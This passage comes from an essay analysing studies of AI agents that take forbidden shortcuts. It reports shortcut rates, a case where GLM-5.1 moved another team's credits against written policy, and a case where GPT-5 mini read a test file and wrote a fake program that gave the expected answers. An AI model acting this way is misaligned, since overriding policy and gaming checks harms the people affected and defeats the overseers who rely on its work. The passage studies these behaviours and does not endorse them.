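| The same, with the task described as critical | 1.9% |
| The same, with a vaguely worded policy | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The fourth and fifth rows are the best evidence that models treat the shortcut as a means. In both, the model may take the shortcut, but models hardly ever do when it gains them nothing. When they did take a shortcut, they had usually tried the official route first.

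In the last row, only the shortcut worked, so an agent that cared only about finishing the task would have taken it whenever it could. The models took it less than a fifth of the time. On the blocked budget task, GPT-5.5 reported how much money was still missing and left the job undone, while GLM-5.1 transferred the credits and said that finance would reconcile them later. Some of the apparent restraint may be inability, because the count doesn't distinguish models that couldn't find or operate the shortcut from models that declined it.

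Averages also hide large differences between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. (No cases in 168 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2% on tasks like these.) In a small follow-up with the official route blocked, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. Giving them an approved way to report the problem cut this to 4 of 18, as did reminding them of the policy. An agent whose only objective was to complete the task would have had no reason to respond to either.

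Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results don't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. That thesis is about agents with many different final goals, and the test can't identify a model's final goals. The test shows that both usefulness and a written policy affect what models do within a task.

### Values that nobody mentioned

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that language models understand morality well, and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and it listed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider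 infecting everybody, it refused, because the point of curing cancer was to save lives and prevent suffering. It also rejected the suggestion of collecting keys and leaving the chests shut.

These answers show that GPT-4o could supply values missing from its instructions, which the chess robot and the paperclip maximiser can't do. They are much weaker evidence about how it would act. Thorstad's question drew attention to the harm, whereas an AI at work would have to notice it for itself. GPT-4o also gave up nothing by answering correctly, since refusing didn't delay any real cure. Thorstad acknowledges that it was far from the best model available, so its successors may understand more, but a model can understand what someone meant and still not do it. In *SysAdmin*, GPT-5 mini failed to compile a database program, read the test file to see what it checked, and wrote a fake program that gave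 the expected answers. It could hardly have thought that the task's designers wanted this.

The blocked tasks in *Instrumental Choices* are a better test, because the models had to act and behaving well meant leaving the job unfinished. They have a different weakness, though. The values were not really unstated, because a policy document in the files forbade the shortcut. A model that left the job unfinished may have been following that instruction, with no concern of its own for the other team's budget.

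The study also doesn't show whether the models that held back were weighing the policy against the task or treating it as a rule. Describing the task as critical made no difference, but that doesn't show they were following a rule, because the official route was open in that version and a model could finish the task without breaking the policy. Researchers could test this by blocking the official route and raising the stakes step by step. If the models were weighing the two, more of them would take the shortcut as the stakes rose, as the workshop AI did when it could make 15,000 paperclips. The rate would stay the same if they were following a rule.
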